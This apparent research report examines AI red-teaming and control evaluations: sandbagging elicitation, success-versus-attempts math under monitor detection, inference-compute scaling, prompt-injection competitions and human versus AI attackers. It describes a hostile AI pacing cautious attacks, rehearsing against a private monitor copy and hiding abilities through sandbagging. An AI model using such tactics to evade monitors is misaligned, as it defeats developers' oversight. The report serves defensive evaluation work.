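Success is harder to interpret. In *an empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning*, the models sandbagged because their system prompts told them to. Countermeasures restored performance, but only because they damaged the models' ability to follow any system prompt. A model with its own reasons to hide an ability would probably have responded differently. The researchers wanted to repeat the test on models trained to sandbag, but struggled to make any whose sandbagging survived even weak countermeasures.

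Another approach is to change a model's internals directly, for example by adding random noise to its weights. The theory is that noise disrupts the sandbagging before it destroys the ability. Tice and colleagues had found earlier that adding noise could restore a sandbagging model's performance. Jang and colleagues also saw performance improve, but only temporarily. In Taylor and colleagues' tests, the effect was small and inconsistent. With the best amount of noise, performance rose by an average of 9% on tasks where models were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they were not.

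More targeted interventions might work better. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that most work on sandbagging has dealt with outward behaviour, and that detectors which read a model's internal activity struggle to generalise to other types of deception. According to *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026), its account of where sandbagging happens inside a model could help an auditor bring out withheld abilities, but could also help a bad actor train sandbagging that resists the auditor.

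Developers can allow for imprecise elicitation with a safety margin, but they need some idea of how much ability they could still be missing. Tests on artificial sandbaggers provide an estimate only for abilities that researchers can already observe. Greenblatt and colleagues could measure how much ability they had recovered because they could use the password to see the model's full performance. Researchers have no such comparison for a model that might be more capable than anyone has observed.

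## How attempts, computation and time change the result

Even an attacker that uses its full ability may need more than one try, so a red team has to decide how many tries it gets. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p each time, the tries are independent, and a failure costs the attacker nothing. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An attack that works 2% of the time therefore has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

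### When detection ends the attempt

Failure is costly if the defender notices it. Suppose each try has a 2% chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 10% chance of detection, after which the developer shuts the system down. The other 88% of the time nothing happens and the attacker tries again. If s is the chance of success on each try and d is the chance of detection, the chance that success eventually comes first is

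s + (1 − s − d)s + (1 − s − d)²s + … = s / (s + d).

Here that is 2/(2 + 10), or about 17%. The uneventful tries only delay the outcome. If the attacker must stop after n tries, its chance of success is [s/(s + d)] × [1 − (1 − s − d)ⁿ].

| Attacker | Success per try | Detection per try | Succeeds within 10 tries | Succeeds within 100 tries | Succeeds with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored | 2% | 0% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
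| Careless | 2% | 10% | 12% | 17% | 17% |
| Cautious | 1% | 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |

The cautious attacker looks slightly weaker than the careless one in a test with ten tries but is far more dangerous over 100. It also takes longer, averaging 50 tries before it either succeeds or gets caught, so if it tried once a week, a month without incident would be very weak evidence of safety. To keep the careless attacker's eventual success rate at 5%, the monitor would have to catch 38% of its tries, 19 times as many as succeed.

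These figures assume that the developer reacts at once. If staff read the alarms only after every tenth try, the careless attacker's chance of eventual success rises from 17% to 25%, because it can still succeed after the monitor has flagged it. If staff react at once but dismiss four out of five correct alarms as mistakes, the chance is 50%.

Letting the attacker retry without penalty is a reasonable model of an outsider who hides instructions in emails, since the outsider can easily send another email from a new address. A hostile AI system inside a company is closer to having only one attempt if the company would withdraw every copy of the model after confirming an attempt. If an alarm only cancels the current task, the system can try again on the next one, much as the outsider can. A system that obtains a copy of the monitor can practice against it in private and save its one visible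 attempt for an attack it has already rehearsed.

### Attackers and defenders with memories

Both formulas assume that every try has the same chance of success, but an attacker may learn from its failures. In Jain and colleagues' tournament between Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, attackers won 0% of battles against Opus and GPT-5.4 in the first round, and 1% against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they had won 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and the success rate was still rising when the battles ended.

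Much of this probably came from learning. In a separate test on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers without that history won none of 36, although they had the same 15 tries. A red team that repeats the same attack, even many times, may therefore underestimate an attacker that can remember earlier attempts.

Memory helps the defender too. In another test, the attacker won 31 of 54 battles when the target started afresh each round, but only 17 of 54 when the target remembered the earlier rounds. With instructions adapted to a continuing conversation, the attacker's wins fell to 8. A monitor that judges each action separately is easier to beat than one that keeps a record of the system's past behaviour, so testers should give the monitor as much memory as it will have in deployment.

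### Why 25 tries did not reach 100%

CAISI's new attacks had raised the success rate against a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent from 11% to 81%. CAISI also tested repeated attempts on the same agent, using five harmful or unauthorised tasks that ranged from sending an innocuous email to a stranger to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and then demanding a ransom. When CAISI attempted each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

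If every attack had independently had a 57% chance of success on each try, the chance of 25 failures in a row would have been less than one in a billion (0.43²⁵), and the average success rate after 25 tries would have been almost 100% rather than 80%. The attacks must therefore have differed in difficulty, unless repeated tries at the same attack tended to fail together. If the tries were independent, at least one attack must have had a chance of about 6% or less per try for 20% to remain unsuccessful after 25 tries. Both averages would fit, for example, if four out of every five attacks succeeded on 71% of tries and the fifth never succeeded.

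CAISI found large differences between the tasks. The success rate was high for getting the agent to download and run a malicious script, and low for stealing files. An average over tasks can hide whether extra tries mostly bring more harmless emails or more stolen data, so testers need to report the curve for each kind of harm.

With only a few attempts, differences in difficulty can be hard to see. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have been 38% with ten attempts, close to the actual rate, but 99% with 100.

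### Power laws

Growth of this kind often looks regular over a wide range. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, found that success against several models approximately followed a power law in the number of attempts, and used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the rate at up to 10,000 with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. If A(N) is the share of requests that succeed at least once in N attempts, the relationship is

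−log A(N) ≈ aN⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the type of input. Once most requests have succeeded, the left-hand side is close to the share that still hasn't.

If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail should shrink exponentially, as (1 − p)ᴺ. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this using data on 159 harmful requests and 128 mathematics problems. The average failure rate across requests falls more slowly because a few requests have a tiny chance of success and keep failing long after the others have succeeded.

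Suppose the chance p that a request succeeds on a single try is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across requests. The average failure rate after N tries is then the mean of (1 − p)ᴺ, which is exactly 1/(N + 1), or 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99. If every request instead had a 50% chance, only 0.2% would still fail after nine tries. More generally, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law with exponent b requires the density of requests with chance p to behave like pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. A smaller b means that more requests are nearly impossible and that success grows more slowly with additional tries. One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of difficult requests, and success against it rose faster than a power law.

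Testers can use the spread of difficulty to forecast success at budgets they cannot afford. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimated it from 100 attempts per request and predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. Their formula carries the failure rate forward from n attempts to N:

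1 − A(N) ≈ (1 − A(n)) × (n/N)ᵅ.

In Gray Swan's results for Opus 4.5, the failure rate fell from 66% at ten attempts to 37% at 100, which corresponds to an α of about 0.25. At that rate, about 21% would still fail at 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 79%. This is only a rough extrapolation from two points. A request with a one-in-1,000 chance of success per attempt will usually fail 100 times in a row, as an impossible one will, so the forecast depends on a guess about how many of each there are. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also reports that success does not follow a clean power law.

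A hostile system that can choose when to act would avoid the hardest tasks, which cause the slow growth in average success. On the easiest tasks, its chance of success would approach 100% exponentially with repeated attempts, unless detection stopped it first.

### The AI Security Institute's studies of computation

An attacker can also put more work into each attempt by using more inference computation, which is the computation a model uses while working on a task rather than during training. Evaluators usually measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and stop a run when it reaches a fixed number of them.

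In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these limits to find out what evaluations miss under the usual ones. The team, mostly from AISI, gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. Each model did five independent runs of every task under each of two conditions. In one, the model was told whether each answer was correct, and in the other, it was told only that its answer had been saved. Models could submit up to 999 answers per run, and the program replaced older parts of a long run with a summary so that the model could continue. The team also used earlier AISI data from two cyber tests, with limits of 50 million and 100 million tokens.

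The table compares two ways of using more computation. The first raises the limit for a single run beyond the top of its usual range. The second keeps the total at the tested limit but divides it among ten separate runs, and counts the task as solved if any run succeeds. Gains are in percentage points, averaged over models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Tested limit (tokens) | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from splitting into ten runs |
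|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 28.3 |

The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because their usual token limits are already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a lower baseline and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%. Performance on mathematics and academic tasks rose by about 22%, though the limit for Humanity's Last Exam was 5 million tokens.

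In cyber tests, performance kept rising as the token limit increased well beyond 10 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI cautions that METR's results suggest this may not hold for all software engineering tasks.

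A low token limit reduces performance on long tasks first. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. No model it tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens needed grew roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task.

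### Newer models gain more

A low limit also tends to understate the abilities of newer models more than those of older ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks where they could make the comparison, and did so more reliably on all but HealthBench. The number of tokens per solution improved less consistently. Newer models also gained less from splitting the computation into separate runs, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long run than with ten short ones.

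AISI summarises a model's cyber ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to four hours, and the best models' from roughly two hours to 14. The estimated rate of progress over the past year was about 60% higher at the larger limit.

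*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that AISI has nevertheless kept a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The limit is sensible for measuring a trend, but a red team that used it would be testing against a weakened attacker.

A newer model can also succeed where its predecessor always fails. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest simulated network so far, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. With their safeguards against cyber misuse disabled, both GPT-6 models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

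### What this means for an AI red team

An AI red team with a low token limit may fail because it ran out of computation, and evaluators will then credit the monitor with stopping it. The limit is likely to affect elaborate sabotage most, since it takes longest. A limit that was generous for last year's model may be too low for this year's, so a developer that keeps the same limit could miss some of the increase in risk.

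None of these studies measured how well a model hides from a monitor, and extra computation might help much less with hiding. AISI thinks the gains are largest where agents can check their own work. On Humanity's Last Exam, answering repeatedly added 25.2 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was correct and 9.3 when they did not. A saboteur can run its code to check that the planted flaw works, but it usually can't check whether the monitor will rate the code as suspicious unless testers supply a copy of the monitor.

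The simulated attacks also leave out most of the consequences of getting caught. The Last Ones represents a small, undefended network, so a model can make easily detected mistakes for millions of tokens and still finish. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that assessments probably now need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, though such assessments are harder to build and their results depend on the defenders' skill. In a control evaluation, ten separate attacks give the monitor ten chances to notice something, but ten times as much planning before a single attack may add none. The gains from splitting computation into ten runs would carry over only if the attacker could make those runs in private and then use the best one.

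The amount of computation the attacker gets should depend on the threat model. An agent that normally uses 2 million tokens on a job might attract attention by using 50 million, but one that works on large projects for days could hide the same amount of planning in its ordinary work.

### Reading a curve of success against effort

Because the result depends so much on effort, AISI recommends reporting a curve instead of a single score. Testers plot the success rate against the number of attempts or tokens, usually with each step along the horizontal axis marking a tenfold increase. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the last score is a lower bound on what the same attacker could do with more attempts or tokens.

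To decide whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit:

g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2.

The measure g is the current growth in success rate, in percentage points per tenfold increase in budget, and a value below one counts as weak growth. By this standard, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten tested on AISI's short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million. The rule is unreliable for small tests. With 100 attacks, one extra success in the second half of the budget gives a g of about 3.3, while no extra successes give zero.

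A curve can flatten for several reasons. On The Last Ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off because it apparently could not get any further, while Mythos Preview levelled off because it had already completed most of the steps. On three of the other benchmarks, more than 90% of unsuccessful runs stopped because the model kept repeating similar answers. A higher token limit alone would therefore have changed little, though a different method might still have worked.

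The careless attacker's curve flattens at 17% because the monitor has usually caught it within 20 tries. That plateau reflects the safeguard's strength only against careless attacks, since the cautious attacker's curve continues to 50%. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests against Gemini 4 Argon, the weaker attackers' curves were also flat, while the strongest attacker's curve kept rising.

A plateau in the attacker's success rate is most informative about the safeguard if the attacker had unused effort, useful feedback and several different methods, and if its success rate kept rising against a deliberately weakened safeguard. If the success rate is flat against the weakened safeguard too, the attacker is probably the limiting factor.

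Even a convincing plateau applies only to the setting in which testers found it. VentureBeat reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without additional safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With the safeguards, the rate was 57.1% after 200 attempts.

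A test at one budget can also rank attacks in the wrong order. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first try but more successful by the fifteenth. Nguyen and colleagues likewise reversed the order of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. A developer comparing two monitors at one budget could also misrank them if one is better against a quick attack and the other against a persistent one.

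Few developers publish enough to reveal such reversals. VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents from around mid-2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how the success of prompt injections changed with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score, and Google and Meta showed no such results.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high at very low budgets because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as more attempts succeed, then rises again when most of the money goes on runs that have already gone wrong. AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average at a limit of 50 million tokens, so an attack that succeeded in one run out of 20 would cost about $200 per success. Cost per success helps predict which attacks a criminal would find worthwhile. But a hostile AI system would spend its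 developer's money, so cost would restrain it only through the limits that the developer sets and enforces.

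## Human and AI red teams compared

Budgets are also hard to match when people and AI models attack the same safeguard. A program can make hundreds of attempts in the time a person needs for a few, but the person may put more thought into each. Nasr and colleagues still attempted a comparison in their study of 12 defences, using 29 scenarios that both their automated search and the contestants in their online competition had attacked. In each scenario, the attacker had to hijack a defended AI agent during a routine task. The search succeeded in 69% of the scenarios, using up to 800 queries on each, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

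### A crowd and its typical member

A scenario counted as a human success if any contestant beat it, and up to several hundred people tried each one. Suppose 200 people each have an independent 5% chance of beating any given scenario. Together they have a 99.9% chance of beating all 29, although a typical member who tried every scenario would beat only one or two. The search ran only once on each scenario. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs could have helped significantly, because the search's results varied a lot from one run to the next.

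Only three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75% of them, about two more than the search, which did better than the other two contestants. The search therefore performed about as well as a very committed contestant, though three volunteers are a small sample.

The crowd's result proves that a successful attack existed for every scenario, so it is the better evidence about worst-case risk. It is poor evidence of how likely any one attacker is to find that attack. Thousands of copies of a hostile AI system would probably differ from a crowd because they would think of much the same things. If all 200 people in the example had had identical ideas, their combined chance of beating a scenario would have stayed near 5%.

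Success rates per attempt can also mislead when contestants choose what to attack. In one of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, 28.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the Spotlighting defence and 43.7% succeeded with it. Contestants weren't told which version they faced. The gap probably arose because different people attacked the two versions, or because the same people had more practice by the time they reached the second, rather than because the defence made the model that much easier to hijack. Prizes affect the rate too. This competition paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge, which gave people a reason to keep attacking scenarios they had already beaten. A developer comparing two monitors should therefore assign testers to them at random and reward what a real saboteur would care about, such as going unnoticed.

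### The Gray Swan competition

Gray Swan ran a larger competition in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final reply. The need for concealment makes the competition closer to a control evaluation than most prompt injection tests are. However, the attack only had to go unnoticed by a user reading the reply, not by a monitor checking the agent's actions.

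The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus looks much less secure when measured by scenario. At least one attack succeeded against it in 13 of the main competition's 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini in all 37.

Skill and effort were unevenly distributed. The top 50 contestants accounted for about 88% of both the attempts and the successes. One person wrote all 63 attacks in a family that worked, with only small changes, in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A red team of ten drawn at random from the 464 contestants would have had about a 2% chance of including that person.

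*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports no sign of a plateau, because the number of successful attacks on each model kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts. But that count includes every rewording of an old idea, even in scenarios that contestants had already beaten, so it could keep rising after they had stopped finding new weaknesses. A curve of newly beaten scenarios would better show whether contestants were running out of ideas.

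Gray Swan then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Opus worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Almost none of the 276 that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes the same one-way pattern. Some of this pattern may be due to contestants refining attacks that worked on a weak model until they beat a strong one. Still, a red team that has practised only on weak safeguards may have learned attacks that don't work against good ones.

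According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has since held further rounds of the competition, up to August 2026, so these success rates describe models that are now about a year old.

### Success and the capability gap

The more capable models in the competition were only slightly harder to hijack. The correlation between a model's score on a science benchmark and attackers' success against it was −0.31, which could easily be chance with 13 models. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger relationship when AI models did the attacking.

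The researchers tested how jailbreaking success depends on the capability gap, the difference in general ability between attacker and target. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. They fine-tuned 22 models to remove their tendency to refuse, then had them try to jailbreak 29 targets, giving more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used up to four published methods that imitate human tactics, with about 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

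An attacker's average success across targets rose almost linearly with its exam score. Success fell gradually as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, about 62%, then quickly once the target's score was higher.

To describe this, Panfilov and colleagues used the logit, which converts a share between 0 and 1 into a number on an unlimited scale:

logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)).

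If the attacker scores a on the exam and the target scores t, the capability gap is

δ = logit(a) − logit(t),

and the success rate follows

logit(success rate) = kδ + b.

The researchers fitted k and b separately for each target, and the median line had k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. When attacker and target are equally capable, δ is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. The logit stretches the ends of the scale, so an improvement from 95% to 98% on the exam counts for about eight times as much as one from 50% to 53%.

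When fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets, the formula closely matched the results against newer reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. The general pattern also held on a second set of requests, but every attacker succeeded more often there. The formula is therefore more reliable for comparing attackers than for predicting their absolute success rates.

Writing an attack and recognising a good one turned out to be separate skills. In a further experiment, Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and changed the model that scored its drafts. A better scorer made no difference to success over 25 attempts, but it raised the success rate of the draft it ranked highest. An AI system that expects to be shut down after one failed attack would need both skills, and a red team that gets 25 scored attempts would barely test the skill of recognising a good attack.

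### The forecast for human testers

Panfilov and colleagues also used the median line to forecast how well people will do against future models. They assumed a human tester is equivalent to a model scoring 89.8% on the exam. The table applies their formula to that assumption and to two alternatives.

| Target's exam score | Success if the human equivalent is 80% | Success if it is 89.8% | Success if it is 95% |
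|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 31% | 64% | 87% |
| 89.8% | 10% | 31% | 63% |
| 95% | 3% | 11% | 31% |
| 98% | 0.6% | 2% | 8% |

In every column, human testers become ineffective as models improve, but the timing depends heavily on a number that nobody measured, since no person took part in the experiments. An exam score is also a doubtful measure of a person's skill at attacking, because someone who is good at deceiving people might still fail the physics questions. Among the AI attackers, success correlated more strongly with the social-science parts of the exam than with the scientific and technical parts, perhaps because persuasion depends on understanding people.

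Four early Llama models also resisted attacks far better than their exam scores predicted. The researchers suspect that unusually heavy safety training was responsible, and they left these models out of the main fit. A developer that trained its models the same way could make human testers ineffective sooner than the forecast implies, without making the models more capable.

The forecast also rests on one kind of attack, persuading a chatbot to answer a harmful request. The AI attackers treated each request separately, whereas a person who finds a trick that works will reuse it on the next request. Better methods made success possible across a larger gap, so a new method could delay the decline. The formula might not hold for a control evaluation, in which the red team usually has to hide something from a monitor.

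Finally, the models are old, and none of the attackers scored above 62%, so applying the line to a person at 89.8% extrapolates well beyond the attackers that produced it. Kurakin and colleagues' tests on current models fit the general idea, since three weaker attackers never beat Gemini 4 Argon but a copy of Argon did. Other recent results fit less well. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) ran two of Panfilov and colleagues' four methods against three models. The attacks succeeded 2.72% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, so robustness can evidently fall from one version to the next, whatever the long-term trend.

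### AI red teams that outperform people

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, written when GPT-4 was its main model, observed that automated red teams often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work. But by July 2026, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find prompt injections, did far better than people. In a copy of the Gray Swan competition with GPT-5.1 as the target, Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

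The 13% is probably an average over human attacks, not the crowd's combined result. Gray Swan's collection of successful attacks includes 109 against GPT-5.1, with no more than nine from any one scenario. The contestants together must therefore have beaten that model in at least 13 of the competition's 41 scenarios, or 32%. GPT-Red clearly outperformed the typical human attack, but it is less certain how it compares with the whole crowd.

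Wallace and colleagues asked GPT-5.5, without special training, to write a single attack without testing it first, and the result did about as well as the average human attack. The model did considerably better when it could test its drafts on the target. GPT-Red, which was trained from GPT-5.5 with roughly as much computation as OpenAI uses for the equivalent stage of its main models, did better still. Two attackers with much the same general knowledge can therefore differ greatly in skill, and the capability gap does not capture that difference.

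The difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red also depended on how hard the task was. In ten data-theft scenarios, the two made similar progress on the easy ones, but only GPT-Red kept advancing on the hard ones. A developer that tested both only on easy tasks might conclude that the cheaper attacker was good enough.

GPT-Red could also rehearse its attacks. OpenAI gave it three goals, such as cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three goals against the real agent. A hostile system with a private copy of its monitor could prepare in the same way.

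Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of new scenarios or classes of attack. Early versions trained against a single target often settled on a narrow range of methods, so the researchers trained the attacker against many targets at once. Google has apparently had similar concerns about variety. According to *AutoPI* (2026), the system that tests Gemini 4 earns rewards for finding new techniques, not new wordings.

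Some evidence suggests that people and models find many of the same attacks. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a new class of attack, but the same idea was the most successful of 27 strategies used by Gray Swan's human contestants.

### What a mixed team adds

A human team adds less to an AI red team the more their successes overlap. Suppose an AI team would beat 80% of weak safeguards and a human team 60%. If the human team beats only safeguards that the AI team also beats, the two together still beat 80%. If their successes are independent, they beat 92%. Suppose also that each team independently beats 10% of strong safeguards, and that a safeguard is equally likely to be weak or strong before testing. If the AI team fails, the chance that the safeguard is weak falls to 18%. If both teams fail and their successes on weak safeguards are independent, it falls to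 9%. Testers can estimate the overlap by having both teams separately attack the same deliberately weakened safeguards and recording which ones each team beats.

In a related comparison, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) had experts and a random search each combine jailbreaking techniques from the same list. The experts' combinations succeeded more often against every model, but in the two most vulnerable models, both approaches did best in the same subject areas. The experts seem to have exploited known weaknesses more efficiently without uncovering different ones. However, they had little opportunity to show originality because they could use only techniques already on the list.

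Results from people who use automation are also difficult to interpret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed attempts at security challenges on a public platform. Users who worked only by hand solved 47.6% of the challenges they tried, those who mixed manual and automated work solved 63.1%, and those who used only automation solved 76.9%. Users chose their own methods, so the lower rate for mixed work doesn't show that human involvement made automation worse. Many of the mixed attempts may have been on challenges that users had first failed to solve by hand. Only 3–5% of users automated anything, and they may have been more skilled to begin with.

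People can question the threat model, suggest a form of sabotage the testers had not planned for, and check whether an apparent success is real, none of which a success rate measures. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgement and leave room for red-teamers to develop their expertise. If models do all the routine attacks, new testers may never get the practice that made the best contestants in the Gray Swan competition so good.

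### When people stop being an adequate stand-in

A human red team gives an upper bound on how well an AI system can attack only until the system becomes the better attacker. The target in a control evaluation is usually a monitor, which may be a weaker model than the system it watches. People could therefore keep beating the monitor long after the system has surpassed them, and their success would be misleading evidence that they were still good substitutes for it.

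Panfilov and colleagues' formula can illustrate the problem, although nobody has shown that it applies to monitors. Suppose human testers are equivalent to a score of 89.8%, the hostile system scores 98%, and the developer replaces a monitor that scores 80% with one that scores 95%. The testers' success rate falls from 64% to 11%, while the hostile system's falls only from 97% to 70%. The human red team's results therefore understate the hostile system's success rate by 33 percentage points against the old monitor and by 59 against the new one, even though neither the testers nor the system has changed.

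Testers can have people and the best available AI attackers work against the same safeguard. If the models find attacks that people missed despite ample time and full information, people's failure to break a safeguard no longer shows that such a model would fail too. Given GPT-Red's results, this is probably already true of prompt injection for most individual testers. It may not be true of sabotage under monitoring, because GPT-Red's advantage came partly from having many attempts and plenty of feedback, and a saboteur gets less of both.

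Comparing human and AI red teams can show that people have fallen behind existing models, but not that they are still ahead of a future one. A model stronger than every available attacker could find an attack that both teams missed.

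## Choosing how strong an adversary to assume

Testers cannot test against an attacker that does not exist yet, so they have to decide how strong an adversary to assume. One option is to use the strongest attacker available, with full knowledge of the safeguards and plenty of time and computation. The other is to match the red team to what the real adversary could probably do, then add a safety margin in case that estimate is too low.

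### The strongest available attacker

Developers have little evidence of how a very capable AI system would carry out deliberate sabotage, so matching one in a test involves guesswork. Testing against the strongest attacker avoids much of this guesswork, because if the safeguard holds, the developer only needs to know that the real adversary is no better than the tested one. Kerckhoffs's principle similarly removes one guess by assuming that the enemy already knows the design.

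"Strongest" has no fixed meaning when applied to an attacker. Shah and colleagues observe that testers can always find another way to improve a model's performance at a task, so there is no clear point at which to stop. In practice, the strongest attacker is the best one the testers could build with their budget. If they give it powers that no hostile system would have, every safeguard fails and the test can't distinguish better safeguards from worse ones.

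Shah and colleagues also limit how far ahead a developer has to look by assuming that AI abilities will not jump while computation and research effort grow gradually. Safeguards then have to withstand only the systems that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale. If a new training method did produce a jump, a developer might find out only after putting the new model behind safeguards meant for a much weaker one.

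### Matching the real adversary

Shah and colleagues take the matched approach when they test whether a model could help someone cause severe harm. They want to know how well the model would score with an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out", which could include fine-tuning, better prompts or more inference computation. They think it would probably be too conservative, and a poor use of effort, for testers to put in more skilled work than such a person would. They concede that the right amount of enhancement is an open question. The answer could matter a lot, because in one case they cite, tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved a model's performance on a security benchmark by up to 20 times.

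AISI models malicious actors who differ in technical skill, expertise and computing power. These can vary separately. A biologist who cannot program might recognise a good answer but be unable to build an agent to produce it. Testers can therefore measure a success rate for each type of actor and combine the rates. Suppose 1,000 novices each have a 0.1% chance of getting past a safeguard, and five experts each have a 20% chance. Each group would produce one success on average, so a developer who considered only the experts would miss half the expected harm.

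A control evaluation has no such population to average over, because copies of one model tend to succeed or fail together. A developer might think there is a 10% chance that the model can beat the monitor every time and a 90% chance that it never can. The average success rate is then 10%, but the developer faces a 10% chance that the safeguard is useless.

Testers who match their effort to an adversary's also need to specify that adversary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one framework 75% for justifying its elicitation against the efforts of potential threat actors. The framework linked the two and listed techniques such as fine-tuning and groups of cooperating models, but it lost marks for not stating the actors' assumed resources. Without that detail, a reader cannot tell whether the testers had a lone criminal or a government in mind.

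### What the EU's Code asks for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice combines the two approaches. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test their models. According to the summary of the relevant appendix in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods that minimise under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must also match the capabilities of potential misuse actors and the model's expected context of use. Testers might adjust the computation, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and prompts.

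The opening recitals of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) call for scrutiny proportionate to the risk, and they let a signatory use a less advanced method if that is enough to rule the risk out conclusively. A developer whose model is plainly too weak to do serious damage would not need an elaborate red team, but a failed attack by a mediocre red team would hardly rule the risk out conclusively.

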